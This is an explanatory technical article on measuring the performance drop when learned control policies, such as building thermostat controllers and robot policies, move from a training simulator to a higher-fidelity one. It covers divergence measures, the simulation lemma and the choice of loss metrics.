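# The Sim-to-Real Gap for Learned Control Policies: Measuring the Performance Drop Between a Training Simulator and a Higher-Fidelity One

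## Policies, simulators and what fidelity means

In control engineering, a policy is a function that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. Engineers often develop policies in simulators because trial and error on a real building, road or robot is slow and expensive and can do damage. Every simulator simplifies reality, so a policy that scored well in one usually scores differently on the physical system. This difference is the sim-to-real gap. Measuring it directly requires the physical system, so many researchers instead measure the difference between two simulators. They develop the policy in a fast, simplified training simulator (L), then run it unchanged in a more detailed evaluation simulator (H). This is called sim-to-sim transfer.

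### A thermostat as a control problem

An office thermostat illustrates all the parts of the problem. Someone enters the temperature they want, called a setpoint, and the heating and cooling equipment works towards it. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (Jang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) automates the choice of setpoints for a simulated single-storey building of 464 square metres with five zones. The controller's action, chosen every hour, is a pair of setpoints, one for heating and one for cooling.

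The state is everything the simulator needs to compute what happens next, including the heat stored in the walls. The observation is the part of the state that the controller receives. In Jang and colleagues' building, the observation consists of twenty numbers, including five weather readings, the indoor temperature and humidity, the number of occupants, the current electricity demand and the date. It does not include the temperature inside the walls, although that affects how fast the rooms cool once the heating stops.

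A transition rule gives the next state from the current state, the action and outside influences such as the weather. The simplest version for a room, which Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) set out in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, treats the room as a single store of heat:

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_o - T}{R} + Q_{hvac} + Q_{int} + Q_{sol}$$

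Here $T$ is the indoor temperature, $T_o$ is the outdoor temperature, $C$ is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, and $R$ is the resistance of the walls to heat flow. The three $Q$ terms are the heat from the equipment, from people and machines indoors, and from the sun.

The reward is a number that scores each step. Jang and colleagues subtract points for electricity and for discomfort:

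$$r = -0.5 \times 0.0001 \times P \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.1 \times D$$

$P$ is the power draw in watts and $D$ is the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied with the temperature. The second term counts only when someone is in the building and $D$ exceeds 20. An occupied hour at 5,000 watts scores −0.25 − 1.5 = −1.75 with 30 per cent dissatisfied, but −0.25 with 15 per cent dissatisfied. Reducing $D$ further below 20 does not improve the score, so training on this reward does not favour policies that provide the extra comfort.

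Action, transition and observation form a closed loop. The setpoint changes the temperature, which changes the next observation, which changes the next setpoint. An error in the transition rule therefore alters the situations the policy encounters later and the actions it takes in them.

Reinforcement learning fits a policy to this loop by repetition. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones weighted less:

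$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

The algorithm starts with a policy whose actions are close to random, runs it in L for a while, and compares what followed each action with what usually follows in similar situations. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with better consequences more likely, and runs the policy again. L has to be fast because training can take many steps. Jang and colleagues used three million hourly steps, about 340 simulated years. The regularities in L shape the trained policy, whether they are true or false.

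### Four kinds of controller

Controllers differ in how much they use a simulator before deployment, and a fixed rule may not use one at all. The default controller that *SINERGYM* (2024) describes for a simulated data centre sets heating to 20 °C and cooling to 23 °C in every zone. The equipment still responds to the measured temperature, but the setpoints never change. Setpoints like these can come straight from a comfort standard. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer as the conventional values.

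A feedback rule reacts to measurements. In the same data centre, the alternative controller in *SINERGYM* averages the indoor temperature over the zones and moves the setpoints by one degree whenever the average leaves the comfort range. The designer may try several ranges in a simulator and keep the best, in which case the deployed rule contains information about L in two or three numbers. According to *ThermoLLM* (2026), such rules remain the most common practical baseline because they are simple, easy to inspect and easy to install in existing building systems.

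Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the building instead of a rule to choose setpoints. At each step, the controller plans the setpoints for the coming hours, subject to limits on temperature and equipment. It carries out only the first action of the plan, then measures again and replans. According to *Counter-Dyna* (2026), either experts spend time building the model by hand or engineers fit it to past data from the building, which must cover a sufficient variety of conditions. Errors in the model affect every plan, though each new measurement corrects the starting point of the next one.

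A typical learned policy gets all its parameters from training in L. The basic policy of Jang and colleagues is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units and roughly 70,000 adjustable weights, whereas a feedback rule has a handful of thresholds. The policy runs without a model or planning, so everything it encodes about how the office heats up and cools down is in its weights.

The borders between these types are not sharp. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, call the line between MPC and model-based reinforcement learning blurry, since both use a model of the dynamics and both may fit it to data. They ran one controller of each type for a month in the same occupied house. The learned controller started from the house's historical data and never trained in a simulator, so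 it has no score in L from which to measure a drop. It saved 20.9 per cent of heating energy relative to a constant setpoint, against 18.1 per cent for MPC, with confidence intervals so wide that the difference means little, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. But most proposals for learned building control do depend on prior training in a simulator, as Mulayim and colleagues point out, and the choice of simulator matters a great deal for those.

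### What makes one simulator more faithful than another

A simulator's fidelity for a stated purpose is how closely it reproduces the real system's mechanisms and measured behaviour.

The simplest way to raise fidelity is to shorten the time step. Take the one-store room above at 20 °C with the heating off and no other heat source, 0 °C outside, and $R \times C$ equal to five hours. A crude simulator that holds the rate of heat loss constant through each step puts the room at 16.0 °C after a single one-hour step and 16.3 °C after four 15-minute steps. The exact solution is 16.4 °C. The longer step overestimates the cooling because heat loss slows as the room cools. EnergyPlus, the building simulator used in Jang and colleagues' experiments, has a more careful method, in which long steps cause different errors by adding lag and damping the building's response. According to Big Ladder Software's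 *Group*, the reference page for these settings, an hour is a "long" step, and steps of about ten minutes or less give more accurate results but take longer to run.

Simulators can also differ in spatial detail. With its simpler settings, EnergyPlus treats all direct sunlight entering a room as landing on the floor. With its most detailed settings, it projects the sun's rays through the windows and calculates how much falls on each wall, floor and window.

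Some simulators include mechanisms that others leave out. He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning*, trained a policy for expressway on-ramps in a fast model of traffic flow and tested it in SUMO, which simulates individual vehicles, including their lane changes and merging. For a second task, managing batteries, solar panels and electric vehicles together, their training model treats the electricity network as a single point, while their test model adds the power flows, voltage changes and losses along a feeder line.

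Simulators also differ in how realistically they model other agents, including people. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) notes that simulators typically reduce people to predefined motion patterns and basic reactions. In a simulated office, for example, staff might arrive at nine every day and never open a window, and a policy may come to rely on that behavior.

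Two simulators can represent the same objects but solve the physics with different accuracy. Robot researchers often train policies in Isaac Gym, which gives up some physical accuracy to run many simulated robots in parallel, and then test them in MuJoCo, whose solver, according to *SKooP* (2026), better models real joints and contact. Contact is hard to simulate because real materials deform, stick and slip, while fast solvers use idealised contact points and simplified friction.

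A simulator can have some of these improvements without the others. One that uses quarter-hour steps but puts all the sunlight on the floor may be finer than another simulator in one respect and coarser in another, so "higher fidelity" often has no meaning without a specified use. In *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent (2015) says that modellers should judge validity separately for each question, that a model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and that the right model is the simplest one that meets its purpose. For example, an hourly simulation may be adequate for estimating an office's annual energy use but too coarse for deciding when to switch the heating on before work.

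When a simulator is used to train a policy, its fidelity should be judged by the policy's eventual performance. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television playing static in the background of a scene. A simulator that omits the static predicts the scene poorly, but it is perfect for control because it gives every policy its correct score.

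How much simulator detail a policy needs also depends on the task. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (2024) compares two near-goal policies for robot soccer on physical robots, one trained in an abstract simulator and the other in a detailed one. Against a goalkeeper alone, the policy from the abstract simulator scored in 7 of 10 attempts and the other in 9, a difference well within the error margins. With a defender added, the policy from the abstract simulator fell to 4 of 10 and the other stayed at 9. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the difference with a defender is large enough to take seriously.

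Drawing on work with humanoid robots, Morgenstein and Masetty (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that a highly faithful model may impede learning, because real-world constraints leave the policy little room to explore. They add that parameters calibrated for one simulator may not carry over to another, since the solvers differ.

### Reality gap and performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and "performance gap" for the difference between one policy's scores in the two. The same distinction applies when H replaces reality. The environments can differ in any part of the decision problem. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences into observation, action, transition and reward. In the office, these might be, respectively, a sensor that reads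 too warm, a boiler that responds late, walls that leak more heat than expected, and a change in the electricity tariff.

The same reality gap can produce very different performance gaps for different policies. Suppose the heating warms the office from 16 to 20 °C in an hour in L but takes ninety minutes in H. A learned policy that starts the heating at seven for an eight o'clock opening wastes no energy in L, but in H it leaves the staff cold for half an hour every morning. A fixed rule that holds the office at 20 °C all night has it warm at eight in both simulators but wastes energy in both. The rule's performance drops less between L and H. Whether it also scores better in H depends on how the reward weighs half an hour of cold against a night of heating.

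A simulator does not have to be exact for a policy to transfer well. Aljalbout and colleagues say that perfect replication is neither achievable nor necessary, provided the policy tolerates the differences that remain. But Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99 per cent accurate overall and still fail at a single crucial transition, and that training for high scores can produce a policy that steers towards that transition.

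Engineers often use domain randomization to try to shrink the performance gap without changing the reality gap. They train the policy on many randomly varied versions of L so that the policy cannot depend on the details of any one version. For instance, Jang and colleagues randomly shifted temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine.

### Why a second simulator stands in for reality

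The most obvious reason to test a policy in a second simulator first is that real-world tests are slow and hard to arrange. Jang and colleagues say that researchers in their field have difficulty getting access to real buildings, and a month in one house yields only a month of data from one winter. Real-world tests are also risky, because an untested policy can chill the occupants, waste energy or strain the equipment, and an untested robot can injure someone. *Booster Lab* (2026), a training pipeline for humanoid robots, therefore replays each policy in MuJoCo and then in Webots before it runs on hardware, and uses the failures to revise the training.

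A simulator can also test two controllers under exactly the same year of weather and the same hour-by-hour occupancy, which is impossible in a real building. Any difference in score then comes from the controllers.

Testing in a second simulator lets researchers control how the two environments differ. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for traffic signals, first calibrates two environments until a policy trained in one produces nearly the same travel times and traffic throughput in the other. It then introduces a single fault, such as a failed detector or a delayed signal change, and runs the policy with no adaptation, which the paper calls direct transfer. Researchers can attribute the resulting loss to that fault, whereas on a real street many differences would act at once.

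Jang and colleagues gave two arguments for treating a finer run of EnergyPlus as a surrogate for the real world. Its dynamics differ slightly from those in training, so it should cause problems similar to those in the real world, and it should be closer to the truth. The first argument is safer, because changing the simulator does test whether a policy depends on details of L. Showing that H is closer to a particular building requires measurements from that building.

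Even a good H cannot reveal an error it shares with L. If both simulators read the same building file, and the file overstates the insulation, the policy may perform as well in H as in L and still fail in the actual office. Testing in H also misses effects that neither simulator contains, such as worn valves or people who block the vents. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore treats every simulated test as a proxy that engineers must check against hardware, and holds that any agreement they find applies only to the policies and conditions they measured.

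## Measuring how much two simulators differ

Researchers can measure how much the higher-fidelity simulator H differs from the training simulator L before comparing any scores. These measurements show where the simulators disagree and, under some conditions, give an upper bound on how much a policy's score can change between them.

### Observation, action, transition and reward

Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, use the same four-part split as Liu and colleagues. To measure one part alone, an experimenter holds the others equal. For a walking robot, the comparisons might look like this:

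| Part | Held equal in L and H | Compared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | State | What the controller receives | L reports the exact speed, H adds sensor noise |
| Action | State and command | The force the motors apply | Motors respond at once in L, 20 milliseconds late in H |
| Transition | State and applied force | The next state | A foot grips the floor in L and slips in H |
| Reward | State, action and next state | The score for the step | L scores forward speed, H also subtracts energy use |

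Da and colleagues attribute differences in observations to simulators that give the controller the full state, whereas real sensors miss some of it. Differences in actions often come from using a coarse set of actions and assuming that commands take effect immediately. Differences in rewards arise partly because designers base the reward on what the simulator can represent, so it cannot sensibly score situations missing from L.

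The boundaries between these categories depend on how the modeller defines the system. A slow motor belongs to the action part if the modeller places it between the controller and the robot, but to the transition part if the modeller treats it as part of the robot. Da and colleagues also list delayed actions among the causes of the reward gap, because a late action earns a different reward. For measurement, it is cleaner to record a reward difference only when the same state and action receive different scores, so that the effect of one slow motor isn't counted twice.

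### Prediction error over one step

The simplest way to measure the transition part is to start both simulators in the same state, apply the same action and subtract one next state from the other to get the prediction error. For the cooling room in the previous section, starting at 20 °C, the simulators with one-hour and quarter-hour steps differ by 0.29 °C after the first hour. The error is half that when the room starts at 10 °C, and zero when it starts at 0 °C, the outdoor temperature. A single figure for the prediction error therefore depends on which states the experimenter averages over.

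Differences can also build up if each simulator continues from its own last prediction. In the cooling room, the two versions drift 0.62 °C apart after five hours and then converge again, since both approach the outdoor temperature. With a balancing robot, a small difference in tilt can instead grow until one simulated copy falls over.

The data are pairs of next states from matched starting points, so the experimenter must be able to set both simulators to a chosen state. This is awkward when H has variables that L lacks. For example, a detailed office model needs a temperature for the inside of each wall, and the measured error depends on the values the experimenter chooses. If H does not allow resets, the experimenter can record a run in H, set L to each recorded state and replay the recorded action. This method tests only the states that the run visited.

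### Divergence between next-state distributions

If the dynamics are random, each simulator gives a distribution over next states instead of a single one. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences in probability:

$$TV(P_L, P_H) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \left|P_L(s' \mid s,a) - P_H(s' \mid s,a)\right|$$

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two simulators assign to any event. If a robot's foot grips the floor with probability 0.98 in the training simulator (L) and 0.97 in the higher-fidelity one (H), the total variation is 0.01. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of H's probability to L's over the outcomes in H, which gives about 0.002 here. It penalises overconfidence in L so severely that it is infinite if feet never slip in L but sometimes do in H, however rarely.

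Aljalbout and colleagues turn such a comparison into a single number for the dynamics by averaging it over the states and actions that occur in the real environment, or here in H:

$$G_{dyn} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim H}\left[D\big(P_L(\cdot \mid s,a),\; P_H(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right]$$

$D$ can be any measure of divergence, and a similar average over observations measures the perception gap. Estimating $D$ takes many runs from each state and action, because one run gives only one draw from each distribution. Dann and colleagues recommend concentrating the average on the region that relevant policies visit. Matching the probabilities of entire trajectories for every policy would be a stronger standard, but they consider it infeasible in large or continuous state spaces.

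### Divergence between the states a policy visits

A further measure runs the same policy in L and in H and compares where it spends its time. The discounted visitation distribution gives each state's share of that time, with later steps weighted less:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$$

Suppose a robot earns one point for every step it stays upright. In L it never falls. In H it falls with probability 0.01 at each step and cannot get up. The next-state distributions differ by 0.01 in total variation, but after 69 steps the robot has fallen in half of the runs in H. With γ = 0.99, the visitation distributions differ by 0.497.

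If both simulators use the same reward, with values between 0 and $R$, the policy's scores in them can differ by at most $R/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation between the two visitation distributions. If the reward depends on the action, these distributions must be over state–action pairs. In the robot example, the limit is 49.7 points, which is exactly the difference in score.

Comparing the distributions of variables in two simulators requires only data from ordinary runs, without resetting either simulator. But the result depends on the policy as well as the simulators, so the experimenter has to measure it again for each new policy. Comparing distributions over dozens of variables also takes many runs. Comparing one or two variables at a time is easier but can miss an unusual combination, such as a cold room full of people.

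### Simulation-gap functions

An average error hides the places where L is especially wrong. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, instead fit a function that limits the error separately for each state $x$ and action $u$. For state variable $i$, the function $g_i$ must satisfy

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[x_i^{next}\text{ in }H\big] - x_i^{next}\text{ in }L\,\right| \le g_i(x,u)$$

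Their L is a deterministic mathematical model, and their H is a simulator with random disturbances. They choose a grid of states dense enough that every possible state is close to a sampled one. From each sampled state, they try every allowed action once in L and many times in H, and average the results from H. They then fit the lowest function of a chosen form that lies above all the measured gaps between L and H. They raise this function to allow for error in the averages and for states between the sampled ones. Allowing for the states in between requires a limit on how much the dynamics can differ between nearby states, which they estimate from data.

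The team tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the simulator Gazebo. Data collection took 8.7 hours, with 441 possible actions and 1,000 repetitions for each state and action. A controller designed to tolerate the fitted gap reached its target without a collision in all 1,000 test runs from one starting position. A controller based on the team's earlier gap function, which treated Gazebo as deterministic, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs.

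The formal guarantee of 95.95 per cent is weaker than it sounds. It applies to the average next state, so it does not ensure that a given run will be safe. The proof also accounts for the sampling error at only one state and action at a time, which does not establish that the limit holds for all of them at once. The limit is also very loose, at about 0.112 for each position coordinate, while the robot can move at most 0.01 in one time step. The collision counts are better evidence that the method helps. The amount of data it needs will restrict it to small systems, since halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of sampled states by eight when the state consists of three numbers and by about a million when it consists of twenty.

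### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how much a policy's score can change for a given error in the transition rule. Kearns and Singh proved a version in 2002 to determine how accurately an exploring algorithm must know its environment before it can plan with its own model. They limited the error in each transition probability, and the accuracy they required rose with the number of states. The version now in common use limits the total variation instead, so the required accuracy no longer depends on the number of states.

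Suppose that L and H have the same rewards, between 0 and $R$, and that their next-state distributions differ by at most ε in total variation for every state and action. Fix a policy, and let $V_L(s)$ and $V_H(s)$ be its expected returns from state $s$. Each return equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state. The immediate rewards cancel, so

$$V_L(s) - V_H(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_L[V_L(s')] - \mathbb{E}_H[V_H(s')]\big)$$

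Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_H[V_L(s')]$ splits the right-hand side in two:

$$V_L(s) - V_H(s) = \gamma\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_L[V_L(s')] - \mathbb{E}_H[V_L(s')]\big)}_{e(s)} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_H\big[V_L(s') - V_H(s')\big]$$

The term $e(s)$ is the error from predicting the next state with L instead of H. No return exceeds $R/(1-\gamma)$, and the distributions differ by at most ε, so $e(s)$ is at most $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$ in size. The other term is γ times the same difference one step later. If Δ is the largest difference over all states, then

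$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon R}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and $R$ = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, and the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. So if a simulator misplaces one per cent of the probability at each step, the bound barely limits how much the scores can differ. Errors in the reward matter much less. If the rewards differ by at most 0.01 per step and the transitions are identical, the scores differ by at most 1.

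Part of the problem is slack in the proof. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, the argument charges for a new error of ε at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the two state distributions instead, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps. With identical rewards, this gives

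$$|V_L(s) - V_H(s)| \le \frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The limit for the same numbers is 49.7. It can't be lowered under these assumptions, because the robot that falls one time in a hundred loses that much. So even the best general guarantee allows a one per cent error to halve the score. To guarantee a loss below ten points, ε must be about 0.001.

The lemma compares one policy in two simulators. An engineer may also want to know how far the best policy for L falls short of the best policy for H. Applying the lemma to both policies doubles the bound. For a task of $T$ steps worth at most one point each, *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) limits this shortfall to $2T^2\varepsilon$. Over 24 hourly steps with ε = 0.01, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 11.5 points out of 24.

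### Deterministic dynamics and Wasserstein distance

When the dynamics are deterministic, total variation cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. In the cooling room example, one simulator assigns all the probability to 16.0 °C and the other assigns it all to 16.3 °C. The distributions do not overlap, so the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, just as they would be if L had predicted 60 °C. With a total variation of 1, the simulation lemma bounds the difference in return at 9,900, although returns span a range of only 100.

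Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For the room it is 0.29 °C. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) illustrates its advantage over total variation with an environment that adds or subtracts $c_1$ at random and a model that adds or subtracts $c_2$. The Wasserstein distance is $|c_1 - c_2|$, so it shrinks as the model improves, while total variation can remain at 1 until the model is perfect.

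A small Wasserstein distance limits the loss only if small differences in state stay manageable. Asadi and colleagues express this with a Lipschitz constant $K$: two states a distance $d$ apart lead to next states at most $Kd$ apart. If the one-step distance between the simulators never exceeds δ, then for a fixed sequence of actions the distance after $n$ steps is at most

$$\delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

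where $K$ is the smaller of the two simulators' constants. For the cooling room, $K$ is 0.8, so the simulators can never be more than 0.29/(1 − 0.8) = 1.45 °C apart. If $K$ were 1.1, the limit after 50 steps would be more than 1,100 times the one-step error.

The reward must be smooth as well. If it changes by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance, and $\gamma K$ is below 1, the values differ by at most

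$$\frac{\gamma K_R\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}$$

Suppose the reward rises steadily with room temperature, from 0 at 0 °C to 1 at 20 °C. The limit is then 6.9 points, which is informative, unlike the total variation bound. If the room starts at 20 °C, the actual difference is only 0.36 points, because the full error of 0.29 °C occurs only in the first hour.

The smoothness condition excludes many interesting cases. For example, a foot that just clears a step ends up in a very different place from one that just catches it. The policy can also break the condition, since a thermostat that switches on at 18 °C responds differently to 17.9 and 18.1 °C. The distance also depends on units, so someone must decide how many degrees of temperature count as much as ten points of humidity.

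### Why small differences can be costly and large ones harmless

The bounds above assume the worst about every state. Substituting the split equation from the simulation lemma into itself repeatedly removes that assumption and gives an exact result, which Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, proves in matrix form:

$$V_L(s_0) - V_H(s_0) = \gamma\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_H[e(s_t)]$$

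The sum runs over the states that the policy visits in H, so an error in L affects the score only if the policy reaches it in H and the error changes the expected future reward. The television static that Dann and colleagues describe has no effect because every picture on the screen has the same expected future reward. A one per cent chance of falling has a large effect because the robot faces it at every step and loses all its future reward when it falls. The effects of different errors can also cancel, and if their sum is negative, the policy scores better in H than in L.

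The time-step error does not affect a rule that holds the room at 20 °C, because the rule supplies exactly as much heat as the room loses. Both simulators therefore predict 20 °C whatever their time step. If a policy lets the room cool overnight, the simulator with the longer step overestimates how fast the room cools each night, which lowers the predicted temperature. In the morning it also overestimates how fast the room warms up, which raises the predicted temperature.

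Feedback can amplify a difference between two models that is nearly invisible without it. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* reproduces a textbook example by Åström and Murray in which two models respond almost identically to a constant input, but the second has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds. Under strong feedback, the first model settles and the second becomes unstable. Reducing the feedback to a fifth of its strength stabilises the second model too, so the effect of the lags depends on how strong the feedback is. The example also includes a third model that is unstable without feedback but behaves almost exactly like the first model with it. Control engineers use the ν-gap, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how much models differ under feedback. It is 0.89 between the first and second models and 0.02 between the first and third.

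Training tends to steer policies towards errors in L, but what the policy is for also matters. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to push a puck with a robot arm, and it failed in all six trials on the real arm. They then used the simulator to train policies that only explored, collected data with them on the real arm, and learned the task from those data, which succeeded in all six trials. The simulator was too inaccurate for learning the precise push, but accurate enough for learning to reach the puck and move it around.

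## Measuring the loss of performance

A simulator can be inaccurate in ways that never affect a policy's score, so researchers also measure the performance loss directly. They compare the policy's average score in L, written $J_L(\pi)$, with its average score in H, $J_H(\pi)$. Several measures of loss use these two averages, and the choice of measure can change which controller ranks best.

### Drops and regret

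The absolute drop is the difference between the scores:

$$D(\pi) = J_L(\pi) - J_H(\pi)$$

This formula is for rewards, where higher is better. For costs such as energy use or travel time, the terms change places, so a positive drop always means the policy did worse in H and a negative drop means it did better. The absolute drop is in the units of the score, such as points or kilowatt-hours. Aljalbout and colleagues define their performance gap without the sign, so a policy that gains ten points in H has the same gap as one that loses ten.

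The relative drop is the loss as a share of the policy's own score in L:

$$D_{rel}(\pi) = \frac{D(\pi)}{|J_L(\pi)|}$$

The excess drop shows whether a learned policy loses more than a baseline controller $b$, usually a simple rule, between the same two simulators:

$$D_{ex}(\pi) = D(\pi) - D(b)$$

The excess drop also equals the policy's advantage over the baseline in L minus its advantage in H. If the excess drop is larger than the advantage in L, the baseline outperforms the policy in H.

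Transfer regret is how far the policy falls short of the best score that any policy can reach in H:

$$Reg(\pi) = J_H^* - J_H(\pi)$$

For costs, the two terms are again swapped. Regret measures how much could be gained from further work on the controller, and it doesn't depend on the score in L. The true best score is rarely known, so researchers usually use the score of the best policy they have found, which can underestimate the regret. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) calls regret the "sim-to-real gap", a name that other researchers use for the drop.

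The following table contains invented scores for three controllers, with the fixed rule as the baseline. The best known policy in H scores 80.

| Controller (invented) | Score in L | Score in H | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Excess drop | Transfer regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 60 | 57 | 3 | 5% | 0 | 23 |
| MPC | 75 | 69 | 6 | 8% | 3 | 11 |
| Learned policy | 90 | 72 | 18 | 20% | 15 | 8 |

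The learned policy has the largest absolute, relative and excess drops, but it still has the best score in H, so it is the best choice of the three for use there. Its advantage over the fixed rule falls from 30 points to 15.

The drop matters more when the engineer has only a score from L and must decide how far to trust it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an argument for preferring the policy with the smaller gap, even if another policy had a higher test score, because its performance in a new setting may be easier to predict. But the survey recommends judging policies mainly by their test scores, since a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), some methods for generating training levels produced agents with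 a small gap because the agents did badly on both the reference training levels and the test levels.

### What a percentage depends on

Suppose a policy's average reward falls from −100 in L to −108.5 in H, a relative drop of 8.5 per cent. Now add 300 points to every episode in both simulators. The same policy, taking the same actions, falls from 200 to 191.5, which is 4.25 per cent. Every other policy also gains 300 points, so the ranking stays the same. In general, adding a constant $c$ to every episode leaves the absolute drop alone and changes the relative drop to

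$$\frac{D(\pi)}{|J_L(\pi) + c|}$$

If $c$ is 100, the score in L is zero and the relative drop is undefined. If $c$ is 101, the score falls from 1 to −7.5, a drop of 850 per cent. The relative drop therefore means very little when the score in L is near zero.

The choice of zero can even change which controller appears the most fragile. If 55 points are subtracted from every score in the invented table, the fixed rule falls from 5 to 2, or 60 per cent, and the learned policy from 35 to 17, or 51 per cent. Changing the units doesn't affect these percentages, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number, which cancels out of the ratio.

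A bonus for each episode adds the same constant to every robot's score, but a bonus for each time step does so only when all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends when the robot falls, a point per step favours robots that stay up longer and can change the ranking.

Relative drops are easier to defend for quantities with a natural zero, such as energy or travel time, but they can still mislead if part of the total is unavoidable. Suppose a building uses 100 kilowatt-hours in L, of which no controller could save more than 20. If it uses 105 kilowatt-hours in H, the increase is 5 per cent of the total but 25 per cent of the part that control can affect.

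Readers also need to know the baseline for a percentage drop. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play the video game Breakout in simulation, then had it play through a camera and an emulated keyboard. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an average person scores 1, the agent's score fell from 11.61 to 0.02. Zhou and colleagues report a decline of about 1160 per cent, which is relative to the average person's score. Relative to the agent's own score in simulation, the drop is 99.8 per cent.

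Bounded scores cause further trouble. A controller that succeeds in 5 per cent of episodes cannot lose more than five percentage points, however badly it transfers. Near the top of the scale, a fall in the success rate from 98 to 96 per cent is a relative drop of only 2 per cent, but the failure rate has doubled. One remedy is to compare the logarithm of the odds, called the logit:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

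The logit of the success rate falls by 0.71 when the rate goes from 98 to 96 per cent, but by only 0.08 when it goes from 51 to 49. The size of the change is the same whether the researcher counts successes or failures. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that when the accuracies of image classifiers on an original and a changed test are plotted on logit scales, the points often lie close to a straight line. The logit is infinite at 0 or 100 per cent, so it needs an adjustment when a controller never fails.

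### Normalised scores

Researchers can avoid the problem of the zero point by placing each score between two reference controllers. *D4RL* (2020), a collection of benchmark tasks for reinforcement learning, gives 0 to a policy that acts at random and 100 to an expert policy. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, apply the same scale to policies that move between simulators with different physics. They measure all three scores in the target simulator, here H:

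$$N_H(\pi) = 100 \times \frac{J_H(\pi) - J_H(\text{random})}{J_H(\text{expert}) - J_H(\text{random})}$$

A constant added to every score cancels from the numerator and denominator. Lyu and colleagues deliberately ignore the score in the source simulator, so their scale ranks policies in the higher-fidelity simulator H but doesn't measure the drop in performance.

The normalized score depends heavily on the random and expert scores used as references. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) lists an expert score of 9,509 for a change in gravity, 12,135 for a change in body shape and 7,357 for a change in friction. A policy with a return of 7,000 would therefore score 74, 59 or 95, respectively. The random score is −280.18 in all three cases, and the expert score for a hopping robot is also identical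 across the three changes. Separate measurements are unlikely to match to two decimal places, so at least some of these references probably come from a different simulator from the one used in the test.

A researcher can normalise the drop by scoring the policy in each simulator against that simulator's own references. In the invented example, suppose a random controller scores 20 in L and 15 in H, and the best known policies score 95 and 80. On a scale from 0 for the random controller to 100 for the best known policy, the learned policy falls from 93 to 88, while the fixed rule rises from 53 to 65. The rule earned fewer points in H than in L, but it came closer to the best known score because that score fell by more.

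A random controller is not always a useful zero, because nobody would install one in a building and almost any sensible rule beats it. With the fixed rule as the zero instead, the learned policy achieves 86 per cent of the possible improvement in L and 65 per cent in H. This version suits an owner who already uses the rule and wants to know how much of the improvement measured in L remains in H.

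### A harder simulator or a policy that depends on L

Performance can drop because H is harder for every controller, for instance because its sensors are noisier or its heating is weaker. It can also drop because the policy relies on something that is true only in L. Better training could prevent this second kind of loss, but not the loss of points that no controller can earn in H.

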